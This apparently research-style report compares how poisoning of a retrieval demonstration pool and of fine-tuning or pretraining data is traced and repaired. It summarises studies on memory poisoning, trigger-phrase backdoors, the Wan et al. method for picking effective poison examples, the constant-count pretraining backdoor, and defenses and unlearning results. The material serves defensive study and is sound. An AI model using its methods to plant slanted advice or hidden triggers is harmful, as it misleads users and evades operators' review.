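A single author produced these results and designed the benchmark, the memory format and the recovery tool. The winning procedure uses the format's source field. The benchmark is public, so others can check it. The procedure also works only if the source field is correct. Deletion by source caught the laundered entries, so their records must still have pointed to an untrusted source.

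The advice assistant's operator would have to treat each account as a separate source, because deleting everything that came through the shared web form would empty the pool. If someone used ten accounts, most of their examples would remain after the deletion unless the operator could link the accounts.

No automatic method removed any entangled poison without destroying the legitimate memory around it. Munirathinam's tool sets such entries aside for a person to examine, and the paper suggests that future tools might cut out only the harmful part. A moderator can already do this in a human-written bank. For example, if a sensible entry about agreeing on a repayment date ends by promoting the loan company, the moderator can delete the last sentence and send the rest back for approval. This is much harder when the whole answer is slanted.

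### Removing too much

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could clean up their own memories, using 310 cases from everyday, office and technical work. In each case, an agent encounters malicious content during an ordinary task and may save it. If it does, the agent later receives a request to repair its memory. The request has the same neutral wording in every case, so the agent has to work out for itself which memory is bad. A repair succeeds only if the malicious content is gone or harmless and every required good memory survives.

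Chen and colleagues ran the cases on 24 configurations, combining two agent systems, four memory designs and three models. Averaged over the configurations, these were the outcomes in the cases where the poison had been stored:

| | All required good memories kept | Some good memory lost |
|---|---|---|
| Poison removed | 56.1% | 30.2% |
| Poison not removed | 6.4% | 7.3% |

The agents removed the poison 86.3% of the time, but in about a third of those cases they damaged something else. The removal rate alone would make the repairs look much better than they were.

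The averages hide a very wide range. The next table gives the lowest and highest rates of successful repair among the three models.

| Memory design | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in files | 46–88% | 37–51% |
| Mem0 | 35–86% | 32–62% |
| Mem0 with entity links | 39–87% | 32–55% |
| A-MEM | 88–93% | 21–49% |

A-MEM had both the best result and the worst, depending on the agent system around it, so an operator can't predict how well a purge will work from the memory product alone. Each configuration ran each case only once, and a model that agreed with human annotators about 91% of the time did most of the judging, so small differences mean little. The gap between A-MEM's two sets of results is far too large to be explained by single runs or judging errors.

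The operator of an advice bank can delete specific entries instead of asking a model to tidy up, which should cause less accidental damage. But they can still delete too many honest entries, which makes the next attack easier. Suppose they delete every entry on family loans that mentions a lender, removing all ten poisoned entries and 12 of the 20 honest ones. If another attacker then adds three entries, about 88% of prompts on the topic will contain at least one of them, compared with 54% if the honest entries had stayed.

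### An invalid entry that the software still retrieves

Many memory systems mark an outdated record as invalid instead of deleting it, so that people can later see what the system held at a given time. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether such a mark stops the record from reaching the agent.

The study loaded five memory systems with pairs of policies, in which the older policy allowed something harmful, such as sending personal data to outside companies, and its replacement prohibited it. Each system went through 810 trials, covering nine scenarios of roughly this kind and nine models, with ten trials per combination. The old records were an organization's own superseded rules and no attacker was involved, so the study examines how revocation works but doesn't address how to detect poison.

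None of the five systems enforced revocation in every case. When the researchers supplied the change as ordinary text, Cognee, langmem and mem0 never recorded that the old policy had been revoked. Zep recorded the revocation in six of the nine scenarios but didn't show that record to the application, which therefore couldn't act on it. Graphiti showed the record but still returned the old policy, as did mem0 when the researchers switched off a filter that is on by default.

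Graphiti and this altered version of mem0 were the two set-ups that returned both policies when the old one had been properly marked. They ranked the revoked policy above its replacement in every scenario. Shen and colleagues suggest that this is because the old rules tended to use more absolute wording, which similarity search favoured. The agents then took the harmful action in 43.1% of trials. The researchers tried several remedies:

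| Remedy | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Telling the model to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Checking the chosen action against current policy | 18.1% |
| Withholding records marked as revoked | 0% |

The instruction did little because the model received only the text of the two policies, with nothing in the prompt to indicate which was current. The action check did better, but the researchers gave it the text of the revoked policies, which a real system would not have.

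Marking an entry has no effect until software uses the mark to keep the entry out of the prompt. In mem0, one setting controlled whether this happened. Changing that setting, with the same data, turned safe behaviour into unsafe behaviour in 39 of 81 combinations of scenario and model, and never the reverse. Keeping marked entries out of the prompt matters at least as much for demonstrations, which a model may imitate however they are marked in the store.

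Shen and colleagues also built a guard between the memory and the agent that withholds marked records and the older of any two records that contradict each other. The guard worked as well as the filter where the systems had recorded the revocation. It also stopped some harmful actions where no mark existed, but on Zep it caught only 4 of 14 revoked records, and it sometimes withheld current ones. An early version guessed which record was older from the order of the search results. With one system this guess was wrong every time, and the rate of harmful actions rose from 0% to 100%. Such a guard would suit the advice assistant poorly, because two entries written in good faith can contradict each other without either being out of date.

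### Keeping evidence without serving it

Operators have good reasons to keep purged entries. Investigators may later connect them to another group of accounts, and a contributor whose honest entry was purged by mistake may appeal. Known poisoned entries are also the best material for testing a review gate. Munirathinam's format therefore hides a record by default and keeps it for the audit trail, and its recovery tool can restore anything it has purged.

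But a mistake, such as a changed setting or a restored backup, could put any retained copy back into use. The operator may also have a duty to erase it. Contributors to an advice bank describe real debts and relatives, and someone may ask the operator to delete a story about them. Munirathinam includes permanent deletion for requests under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law.

A reasonable compromise is to move purged entries to a separate store that the retrieval software has no permission to read, and set a date for deleting the text. This is safer than marking the entries in the main store, where a new search feature could still return them if it didn't check for the mark. After deletion, the operator can keep the account, the dates, the reason for removal and a hash of the text. The hash would identify an exact resubmission, but not a reworded one.

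### Gradual forgetting

Deletion forces a decision about each entry. DREAM, a system for agent memories that *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* describes, instead gives every entry a weight between 0 and 1 and lowers the weights of suspicious ones over time. The weight multiplies the similarity that determines an entry's rank:

$$\text{rank score}=w_i\cos(v_q,v_i)$$

Here *v*ᵩ is the query's vector and *v*ᵢ is the entry's. Between tasks, the software adds a little random noise to each entry's vector and measures how well the entry holds up, using its similarity to the original vector and to the average of the whole memory. Entries that score unusually low gain suspicion, *s*. The software also tracks how useful each entry has been in past tasks, *c*. In each cycle, a suspicious entry's weight changes as follows:

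$$w_i\leftarrow w_i\,e^{-\lambda_i},\qquad \lambda_i=\lambda_0(1+k s_i)(1-c_i)$$

The constants *λ*₀ and *k* control how quickly an entry loses weight. The values that worked best for EHRAgent on one hospital database were *λ*₀ = 0.4 and *k* = 10. With these values, an entry with a suspicion of 0.1 and no record of usefulness loses 55% of its weight per cycle and has 9% left after three cycles. An entry that looks stable and has proved useful regains weight, so one that was downweighted by mistake can recover.

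Against the trigger attack from *AgentPoison*, DREAM cut the success rate on that database from 100% to about 2% with GPT-5.4-mini, and accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 71% to 85%. Against MINJA, which poisons a memory through normal use, it cut the success rate from 91% to 2%. But on a question-answering task with the same model, 12% of MINJA attacks still succeeded against DREAM, while a model that audited the memory stopped them all. DREAM was also sensitive to its settings. On that task, its accuracy without an attack was 61% at best and fell to 32% when *k* was too high.

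There are three reasons to doubt that this would work for the advice assistant. The assistant's vectors leave out the answers, so a slanted answer to an ordinary question would on average score the same as an honest one. The two could be distinguished only by their record of usefulness, and users may well be satisfied with a slanted recommendation if it is plausible. DREAM also assumes that only a small share of the memory is poisoned, which may not hold for a small topic even if it holds for the pool as a whole.

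The third reason is that the method can suppress honest entries. The published rule lowers the weight of any entry that hasn't proved useful enough, even if it isn't suspicious. With the values above, an entry with no credit for usefulness would keep 14% of its weight after five cycles. Advice on a rare problem could lose most of its weight because nobody had asked about that problem yet.

A lower weight doesn't guarantee exclusion either. A poisoned entry with a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 0.5 has a rank score of 0.45, which puts it above an unrelated honest entry at 0.3. On a topic with only two honest entries, it would get one of the five places. Gradual forgetting suits entries that an operator only suspects are poisoned, but there is no reason to keep serving a known poisoned entry at a lower weight.

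### Checking the result

A purge can appear to have worked because the software happens not to retrieve the remaining poison. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026), which concerns memories in multi-agent systems, therefore measures how much of the retrieved poison enters a prompt separately from how much of the stored poison is still active after a dormant period. The first can be low while the second is high. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) also warns that a drop in retrieval is not enough to show that a system has forgotten something. After-DeleteBench, a benchmark covered in the survey, tests whether deleted material can be reconstructed, whether it gets back into the memory, and whether the agent recalls it in a later session. It compares the results with those of a system that never had the material.

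The operator of the advice assistant could make the same comparison by restoring a backup from before the first poisoned entry arrived, adding the later entries they trust, and putting the same questions to this version and the purged one. If the purged version still mentions loan companies more often, some poisoned content remains in it.

One clean answer to the original complaint is weak evidence. Even if the assistant doesn't give the planted advice in 20 reruns, it could still give it almost 14% of the time. It takes about 150 clean answers to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 2%. The questions should vary in wording, and some should include circumstances that might activate a dormant entry. In Gao and colleagues' tests, dormant records had much more influence when the right condition arose, so ordinary questions could miss them.

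Even thorough testing covers only what the operator has found. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends that operators who claim to have recovered should list the derived items they repaired and tested, the ones they couldn't reach, and the remaining uncertainty. For the advice assistant, the items out of reach might include answers stored by a partner's website.

### Beyond the pool

Deleting a poisoned entry cannot reverse some of its effects. A user may already have signed a loan agreement, or an agent may have sent a payment. If the prompt log records which user sent each prompt, the operator can identify and warn those who received the bad advice. Such a log also records who has asked about family debts, so the operator has to decide in advance how long to keep it.

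People also paste the model's answers into forums, handbooks and the memories of other assistants, and other developers may train models on them. Editing the pool does not correct these copies or models. An honest user who liked a poisoned recommendation may even submit it to the pool as a new example, in their own words and from an account with no connection to the attacker.

Finally, deleting poisoned examples doesn't restore entries the attacker kept out. If the attacker's accounts also voted on submissions, they may have blocked honest entries that recommended saying no to the brother. The operator should reopen those rejections as well as the approvals, because the blocked entries would have competed with the poisoned ones.

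## How training-data governance handles the same risk

If the operator of the advice assistant fine-tuned a model on the 1,000 question-and-answer pairs instead of retrieving them, the pair that recommends a loan company would fall under training-data governance. This covers how developers source, document, filter and audit training data, and how they later remove its influence from a model.

### From collection to release

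Developers often collect examples by downloading datasets that other people have compiled. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, hosts more than 100,000 datasets. The developer filters the data and trains the model on what remains. For each example, the training software measures the *loss*, which is high when the model assigns the example's response a low probability, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. A full pass through the data is called an epoch, and fine-tuning may take several. The developer then evaluates the model and releases it as a service or publishes the weights.

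The loan-company pair has to get past the filter only once. After training, the operator can't use a prompt log to trace a bad answer back to the pair. If the operator has published the weights, other people may already have copied the model and trained it further.

### Poisoned instruction tuning

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) examines how an outsider could poison instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions. The researchers used Super-NaturalInstructions, an open collection whose organizers encourage anyone to submit tasks. Its entries are worked examples that could equally serve as demonstrations. Each training prompt in the study included two demonstrations, which the researchers did not poison.

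Wan and colleagues imagined an attacker who wanted models to judge any text that mentioned "James Bond" as positive. They trained models with 770 million to 11 billion weights on ten datasets about sentiment or toxic language, with roughly 500 examples each. They typically spread 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the training data, over five of the datasets. They then inserted the name into negative texts from 13 tasks that were not in the training data.

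To choose effective examples, they scored each candidate text *x* by

$$\phi(x)=\mathrm{Norm}(\mathrm{count}(x))-\mathrm{Norm}(p(\text{positive}\mid x))$$

Here *count* is the number of times the name appears, *p* is the probability that another model assigns to a positive label, and *Norm* rescales each quantity to between 0 and 1. A high-scoring text repeats the name and has a low *p*. Training a model to label such a text positive therefore changes the weights associated with the name more than an easy example would.

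With 100 wrongly labelled examples, the models misjudged 92.8% of the negative texts. When the labels had to be correct, the attacker could only use weakly positive texts, and the error rate was 55.6% with 100 examples and 77.6% with 400. Accuracy on ordinary texts did not change.

In another experiment, Wan and colleagues tested an attack meant to break the model's output on every kind of task whenever the name appeared. They kept the number of poisoned examples at 756 and varied how many training tasks contained them. With two poisoned tasks, scores fell by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1 points an unpoisoned model lost when the name was inserted. With 36 tasks, they fell by 43 to 46 points. Spreading the examples across more tasks strengthened the attack because the model then learned a rule that carried over to new tasks. An attacker on a retrieval pool gains instead by concentrating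 entries on one topic.

### Ten examples and no trigger

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) added ten poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones so that a model would mention a chosen country, animal, year or person whenever it performed one kind of task, such as writing a poem. Unlike the 2023 attack, this one needed no trigger phrase. It is similar to the loan-company attack.

They fine-tuned 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. On average across 16 versions of the attack, 38.8% of the poems contained the planted content. With the most effective version for each model, the rate exceeded 70% for 11 of the 12 models and reached 91.5% for one. Model size had no consistent effect. The planted content appeared in only about 0.5% of answers to other tasks, and scores on three standard benchmarks changed by one percentage point on average, so a developer who relied on those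 benchmarks before release would have missed the attack.

Some models learned a general rule from very few examples. In one version, the ten poisoned poems mentioned seven different years from a fixed list of 56. The poisoned models mentioned 39 different years on average, and 82% of the years in their output had not appeared in the poisoned poems. Deleting or blocking the exact planted words would therefore not have been enough.

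The ten poisoned examples made up about 1% of the dataset, but they were the only examples of the target task, since the 1,000 clean examples came from 20 other tasks. No honest examples offset the poisoned ones, as with a thinly covered topic in a retrieval pool. The results don't show how well ten poisoned pairs would work in a pool that also contained 20 honest ones on lending to relatives. Two other writing tasks, whose instructions left the model less freedom, had lower average rates of 22.0% and 12.3%.

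Attack success also differed greatly between training methods. The results above come from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. When Sun and colleagues updated all the weights instead, average success fell from 43.1% to 4.7%. They suggest that LoRA concentrates the poison's influence in fewer weights. But they also used a learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, ten times higher for LoRA. Wan and colleagues had found that a tenfold lower rate cut their attack's success from 92.8% to 29.9%, so the choice of method may explain only part of the gap.

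### A number of documents, not a percentage

Most of a model's training is pretraining, which comes before fine-tuning and uses text largely from the public web. Researchers used to describe an attacker's power as the percentage of this text the attacker could poison, which made large models seem safer because their datasets are bigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to train the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

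The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. Similarly, when the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, whether there were 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

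Clean data therefore protects a trained model less than it protects a pool. If software draws demonstrations at random, doubling the number of honest entries roughly halves how often a poisoned one reaches a prompt. In these training runs, even a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference, perhaps because ordinary text contains nothing that contradicts a rule about a rare trigger. A slanted recommendation has no such trigger, and honest advice on the same topic contradicts it. The finding that a constant number of poisoned documents is enough may therefore not apply to the loan company.

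Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the effect survives the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and they call earlier evidence on this inconclusive. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the planted behaviour.

### Documentation and hashes

Dataset documentation is the training-side counterpart of provenance records. It describes where the examples came from, who collected them and how, and what the compilers removed. A published hash lets a developer confirm that a downloaded file is the one described. Hashes are especially useful when a dataset is distributed as a list of web addresses, because a listed page may change before a developer downloads it.

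Like a signature on a pool entry, a hash can't reveal poison that was already there when someone computed it.

Documentation can be more useful if it includes counts of examples by source and task. In the *PoisonForge* datasets, these counts would have shown that all the poem-writing examples came from one source. But this detail is easily lost when developers merge collections. Wan and colleagues note that Google's FLAN-PaLM was trained on more than 1,000 open datasets. If its developers recorded only the datasets and not the source of each example, they would have to search a whole dataset after a report about one dishonest contributor.

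A developer also needs a record of which dataset version went into which model. Otherwise, someone who discovers poison in a dataset can correct the file but can't tell who is still using a model trained on the poisoned version. There seems to be little experimental evidence on how much documentation reduces poisoning, so the case for it rests mostly on how it would help investigators.

### Filtering and human audit

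Developers who train a model can filter examples by how the model learns each one, which the operator of an example pool normally cannot do. Wan and colleagues trained a model on the poisoned data for two epochs, ranked all the examples by loss and removed those with the highest loss. Wrongly labelled examples tend to have a high loss early in training because the rest of the data contradicts them. Removing 6.3% of the training set, or about 315 examples, eliminated half of the poison. Only 50 of the removed examples were poisoned, so roughly five in six were clean.

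The researchers also tried limiting how much the model learned:

| Measure | Negative texts misjudged | Loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | – |
| Remove the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss | 35.2% | 3.0% |
| Stop after two epochs instead of ten | 21.4% | 4.5% |
| Use a tenth of the learning rate | 29.9% | 8.0% |

All three defenses helped considerably, but each made the model worse at its ordinary work, and a developer who hasn't noticed an attack has to decide whether to accept weaker performance as a precaution. The filter's effectiveness also depends on when the examples are ranked. After six epochs, the model had learned the poisoned examples too, so when the researchers ranked the training set by loss, they had to remove 53.2% of it to eliminate half of the poison, which is slightly worse than removing examples at random.

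According to *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), filters of this kind don't work against poison with correct labels. Slanted advice would probably be hard to filter for the same reason, since a recommendation to use a loan company isn't an error that the other examples clearly contradict.

A person can audit a small fine-tuning dataset much as a reviewer checks submissions to a pool. Reading 100 randomly chosen examples from a *PoisonForge* dataset would miss all ten poisoned ones about 35% of the time. Reading every example of each rare task would be more reliable, because the poisoned poems stood out. In the versions that planted a fixed word, it appeared in capitals, often five times in one poem, which the researchers' automatic check for natural wording didn't address.

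Reading a random sample of pretraining documents is close to useless for finding poisoned ones. If the documents in Souly and colleagues' largest dataset averaged 1,000 tokens, there would be about 260 million of them, and someone who read 10,000 at random would have roughly a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. A human audit can still help if software first selects suspicious documents, but the reviewers won't see any poisoned documents that the software fails to select.

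### Limits per source

A developer can also limit how much text comes from any one website or account, which corresponds to a contributor cap. Because the number of documents needed to poison a model stays nearly constant as the dataset grows, a limit set as a percentage of the data can allow too many. If a developer with 260 billion tokens of text allowed each source 0.01% of the total, one source could supply 26 million tokens, or about 15,500 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. That is 62 times the number that was enough to poison the model.

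A limit of 0.0001% would allow about 155 such documents, which is between the number that failed and the number that worked. But it would restrict every honest source to 260,000 tokens, roughly the length of two novels, and an attacker could evade it by publishing on two websites. Strict limits therefore seem more practical for small fine-tuning datasets than for text from the open web, because the developer of a small dataset can at least ask who the contributors are.

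### Voting among separately trained models

A developer who can't identify the contributors can instead limit each example's influence. The developer splits the dataset into partitions, trains one model on each and has the models vote on every answer. A poisoned example then directly affects only the model trained on its partition.

This gives a guarantee that is simple to calculate. Let *V*₁ be the number of votes for the leading answer and *V*₂ the number for the runner-up. In the worst case, each poisoned example corrupts a different model and moves its vote from the leader to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The result can't change if an attacker alters at most *k* examples and

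$$V_1-V_2\ge 2k+1$$

If the 20 models vote 14 to 6, changing any three examples cannot alter the answer, and if they all agree, even nine changes cannot.

Long answers are harder to choose by vote, because 20 models will seldom write the same paragraph. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have the models vote on one token at a time, then all continue from the winning token. This prevents unpoisoned answers from losing because their wording varies, which can happen when the vote is on complete answers to prompts with randomly drawn demonstrations. Ghitu and Wicker also calculate how many examples an attacker would have to change to produce a particular harmful output, which usually takes more changes than altering the answer in any way.

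The largest test used 50,000 examples of an agent choosing software tools, divided into 500 partitions of 100. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the agent call a different tool. The agent chose correctly 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. The method is practical only if a model can learn the task from one partition, and here 100 examples were apparently enough to help.

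The researchers also ran an actual attack on preference data, which consists of pairs of responses with one marked as better. It altered 10% of the data to make models bring up a chosen name or subject. They compared one model trained on everything with a vote among 20 models. These are some of the attack success rates at the lower of two temperatures, a setting that controls how random the output is:

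| Model | Planted subject | One model | Vote among 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Trump | 35.7% | 1.49% |
| OLMo-1B | Starbucks | 24.3% | 1.56% |
| Gemma2-2B | Tesla | 10.9% | 0.52% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Immigration | 33.6% | 3.72% |

Voting reduced the attack's success in all 12 combinations of model and subject at both temperatures. At the higher temperature, the largest remaining success rate was 5.73%. The Starbucks result is the closest to the case of a planted loan company.

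The guarantee does not explain these results. With 20 models, it covers at most nine altered examples, and an attacker who alters 10% of a large dataset will almost certainly affect every partition. The vote may have worked because each model was trained on only a twentieth of the poisoned examples, perhaps too few to learn the pattern. Each model was also trained on only a twentieth of the clean data, so it may have learned less from the preference data in general.

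Training 20 models takes less computation than it sounds, because each one learns from a twentieth of the data, so together they process about as many examples as one model would. Ghitu and Wicker trained and deployed their 500 small models in under two hours on a single graphics processor. Most of the added computation comes from generating answers, because all 20 models have to run for each token. With 500 models on one processor, a response took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running enough processors in parallel would remove the delay but not the added computation.

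A developer could strengthen the guarantee by putting all of one contributor's examples in the same partition. The *k* in the formula would then count contributors instead of examples. An attacker could corrupt at most one vote per account, however many examples they submitted, so an attacker with ten accounts could still corrupt up to ten votes.

### Retraining and unlearning

Retraining from scratch without the poisoned examples removes their influence completely if the developer has found them all. Because retraining is expensive, researchers have developed *unlearning* methods, which adjust a trained model to behave as if it had never seen certain examples. Privacy laws that let people demand the deletion of their data prompted much of this work.

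*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions. Each method was given the exact set of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. One of the models tested was GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fine-tuned on film reviews poisoned with Wan and colleagues' method. None of the methods tried on GPT-2 removed the effect of the poison, and one lowered the model's accuracy by about 10%.

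Some attacks on image classifiers were easier to undo. One had lowered general accuracy to 69.6%. Continuing to train on the clean images raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% after retraining. Continued training usually failed against attacks that targeted particular images. *MUBox* (2025) also found that results on an image model varied with the type of attack and the amount of poison.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simpler models. Poisoned examples moved the weights further than ordinary examples did, so a short correction could not fully undo the shift. The poisoned examples also moved the weights in a direction almost perpendicular to the changes that clean examples produce, so further training on clean data improved general performance without reversing the damage.

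A developer can easily believe that unlearning has worked when it hasn't. Most of the methods did well on a standard test of whether a model still shows signs of having trained on an example, but a more sensitive test found that every method had left traces. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers use the term "machine unlearning" too loosely, describes poison as a good test of unlearning because the attacker wants to change the model's behaviour, not make it memorize text. A model that can no longer repeat the loan-company pair might still recommend the company.

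These experiments assume that the developer has identified every poisoned example. If some remain, even complete retraining can fail because the new model learns the planted behaviour from them. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, attackers manipulated 1% of the training data, and retraining did not remove the harm even when the developer had identified 80% of the manipulated examples. This fits the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. If someone plants 1,000 and the developer finds 800, the remaining 200 may be enough to teach the model the planted behaviour.

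Unlearning can do better than retraining in this situation. A method called SSD, which weakens the weights most closely associated with the known poison, removed the effect of one trigger attack when the developer knew only 10% of the manipulated data. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved on SSD and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But SSD was among the methods that failed in Pawelczyk and colleagues' tests, even with all the poison identified. It may work well only when a simple trigger leaves a concentrated mark on the weights, which a general slant in advice might not do.

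Sivapiromrat and colleagues tried something between unlearning and full retraining. They used the 2023 method to plant several triggers in Llama-3.2-3B, and the attack succeeded 90.29% of the time. They then reset some of the model's layers to their values before fine-tuning and retrained only those layers on data without the poison:

| What they reset and retrained | Share of weights | Attack success |
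|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 90.29% |
| Word-embedding layer | 12% | 86.61% |
| MLP layers | 66% | 26.81% |
| MLP and embedding layers | 78% | 22.97% |
| Whole model | 100% | 22.56% |

The MLP layers process each token separately, and researchers think they store much of what a model learns. The model misjudged about 20% of texts even without a trigger, so the last two rows show almost complete recovery. The layers had to be reset first, because retraining them from their poisoned values did not work. The method requires a copy of the model from before the attack and a list of all the poisoned training data, and it still meant retraining most of the weights.

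Partitions reduce retraining because the developer has to retrain only the models whose partitions contained poison. Ten poisoned pairs assigned at random to 20 partitions will affect about eight partitions on average. If all ten came from one account and the developer grouped the data by account, they will affect only one.

### Keeping contributions separable

Some newer designs prepare for removal before training starts by confining what the model learns from each source to a part that someone can later switch off. A demonstration pool is the simplest version, since the contributed examples stay outside the model. The designs below try to make removal similarly easy while still training on the data.

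*FlexOlmo* (2025) gives each data owner a copy of a public model with seven billion weights. The owner trains it on private data, and the developers combine the results as separate modules. They can withdraw an owner's data by leaving out that owner's module. In one comparison, the combined model averaged 47.8 over eight benchmark scores, while an unrestricted model trained on all the pooled data with twice the computation averaged 51.5, so separation lowers performance somewhat. Giving each contributor a module of this size is feasible for several institutions but not for 1,000 members of the public. *Separable Expert Architecture* (2026) proposes smaller components that hold what a system has learned about each user, so that the operator can delete one user's component without changing the shared weights.

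*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes GRAM, which trains a common core and several removable modules in a single run. A developer can then make versions of the model that each lack a different kind of knowledge by removing modules, rather than filtering the data and training a new model for each version. Knowledge removed this way was nearly as hard to recover as if the model had never trained on the data, while knowledge removed by ordinary unlearning could be recovered.

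Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) achieved the finest separation so far in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*. They trained a model with one billion weights on Wikipedia, treating each of about six million articles as a separate source. In each MLP layer, every article activated the same 500 neurons, plus its own random 100 of another 8,000. Facts that appeared in only one article tended to be stored in that article's 100 neurons, because other articles interfered less there, while facts that appeared in many articles were stored in the shared 500.

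When the researchers switched off an article's neurons, the model lost most of the facts found only in that article and kept those it shared with others. The result closely matched retraining without the article, and the model did as well as an ordinary one on general language tests. In a second study, they removed the Harry Potter books. Retraining failed to restore the removed knowledge, although it reversed ordinary unlearning in fewer than ten training steps.

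The articles' selections of neurons overlap, so permanently deleting neurons becomes a problem when many articles are removed. Deleting one article's neurons would remove about one of the 100 selected for any other article, but after 80 such deletions the average article would have lost about 63. The operator can avoid this by leaving the neurons in place and never activating a removed article's selection, as long as the software applies that rule reliably.

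None of these designs has published results against poison, and coordinated accounts could be a serious problem for the last one. If someone submits the loan-company recommendation through ten accounts, the training software will treat it as information from ten sources. Some of it could end up in the shared neurons, which hold whatever many sources have in common, and would remain there after all ten accounts were switched off.

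## One poisoning incident handled both ways

Suppose two organisations hold the same 1,000 question-and-answer pairs. An attacker wrote ten of them, which refer people who ask about lending money to relatives to a loan company. Another 20 pairs, all honest, cover the same topic. The first organisation uses the pairs as a demonstration pool and retrieves five for each query. The second used them to fine-tune an open model with eight billion parameters, which now answers without examples.

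The traffic figures are also invented. Each service answers 10,000 queries a day, 200 of them about lending to relatives. Under the invented odds given earlier for slanted advice, the pool leads the assistant to recommend the company in 41% of those 200 answers, or about 82 a day. This example assumes the same rate for the fine-tuned model. That rate is close to the 38.8% average that Sun and colleagues measured with ten poisoned training examples, although their datasets had no honest examples of the same task.

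### From the complaint to the repair

After three weeks, when each service has given about 1,700 slanted answers, a user complains to each operator.

Both operators can stop the harm within minutes. The pool operator switches off retrieval for questions about family loans. The training operator restores the model from before fine-tuning, if someone kept a copy, but this also discards what the model learned from the 990 honest pairs.

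Next, both operators have to find the poisoned examples. The pool operator starts with the prompt log and reads the 30 entries on the topic, which takes an hour at two minutes each. The training operator has no such log but can search the 1,000 pairs for the company's name in seconds. That search misses any pair that supports the attack without naming the company, for example by saying that formal terms prevent resentment. Reading only the 30 pairs on the topic isn't safe either, because a training pair on any subject adjusts the same weights. Reading all 1,000 pairs would take about 33 hours.

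To confirm the cause, the pool operator reruns the bad queries without the suspect entries. The training operator has to train again without the suspect pairs, which costs less than one might expect. A common estimate of the arithmetic in training is six operations per weight for each token processed. If a pair averages 300 tokens and the model goes through the dataset three times, that gives

$$6\times(8\times10^{9})\times(9\times10^{5})\approx4.3\times10^{16}$$

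A graphics processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about seven minutes. The operator would have time for several trial runs, each leaving out a different group of pairs, and would probably spend far longer testing the results than producing them.

Poison in pretraining data would take far more computation to remove. The same estimate for the largest model that Souly and colleagues pretrained, with 13 billion weights and about 260 billion tokens, comes to 2 × 10²² operations, or more than six years on the same processor. A thousand processors could do it in two or three days if they lost no time coordinating, but few organisations that run an advice service have that many.

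### The two incidents compared

| | Demonstration pool | Fine-tuned model | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could add the ten pairs | anyone with access to the web form, on any day | anyone whose pairs reached the dataset before training | – |
| What a reviewer could inspect | every entry, and its effect on test answers | every pair and the finished model, but a pair's effect only by retraining | – |
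| Slanted answers per day | about 82, nearly all on family loans | about 82, plus perhaps 49 on other subjects | invented traffic; the 49 uses a measured rate |
| How to trace a bad answer | prompt log, then reruns without the suspects | text search, then retraining without the suspects | – |
| Time to stop the harm | minutes | minutes, if the earlier model still exists | illustrative |
| Time to find and remove the poison | about an hour to read, minutes to delete | about 33 hours to read, seven minutes to retrain | illustrative |
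| Main cost | staff time | more staff time, some computing, a new release test | illustrative |
| Clean answers needed to check the repair | about 150 on the topic | the same, plus about 600 on other subjects | calculated |

The extra 49 answers come from Sun and colleagues' finding that planted content appeared in about 0.5% of answers to other tasks. Because most queries, 9,800 of them, are about other things, even this low rate adds more than half as many answers as the topic itself does. The rate might not apply to a loan company. If it did, the training operator would need about 600 clean answers on other subjects to be reasonably confident that the rate had fallen below 0.5%.

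Published tests support the direction of this difference better than its size. Deleting known poison undid most of its effects in Gao and colleagues' tests on agent memories. Unlearning failed in Pawelczyk and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, so the training operator here retrains instead. Neither experiment timed a real investigation.

Both repairs depend on finding the poisoned pairs. If each operator finds seven of the ten, then under the invented odds about 8% of the pool assistant's answers on the topic would be slanted, down from 41%. The training operator can't calculate a similar figure because nobody knows in advance how the three remaining pairs will affect a model. They have to retrain the model and test it.

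### Is a pool easier to govern?

People who favour steering by example point out that an operator can read a pool and undo a change to it. The incident supports this, but the advantage over fine-tuning is smaller than it looks when the fine-tuning dataset has only 1,000 pairs. The advantage is much larger when the alternative is a big model that somebody else trained on data the operator has never seen.

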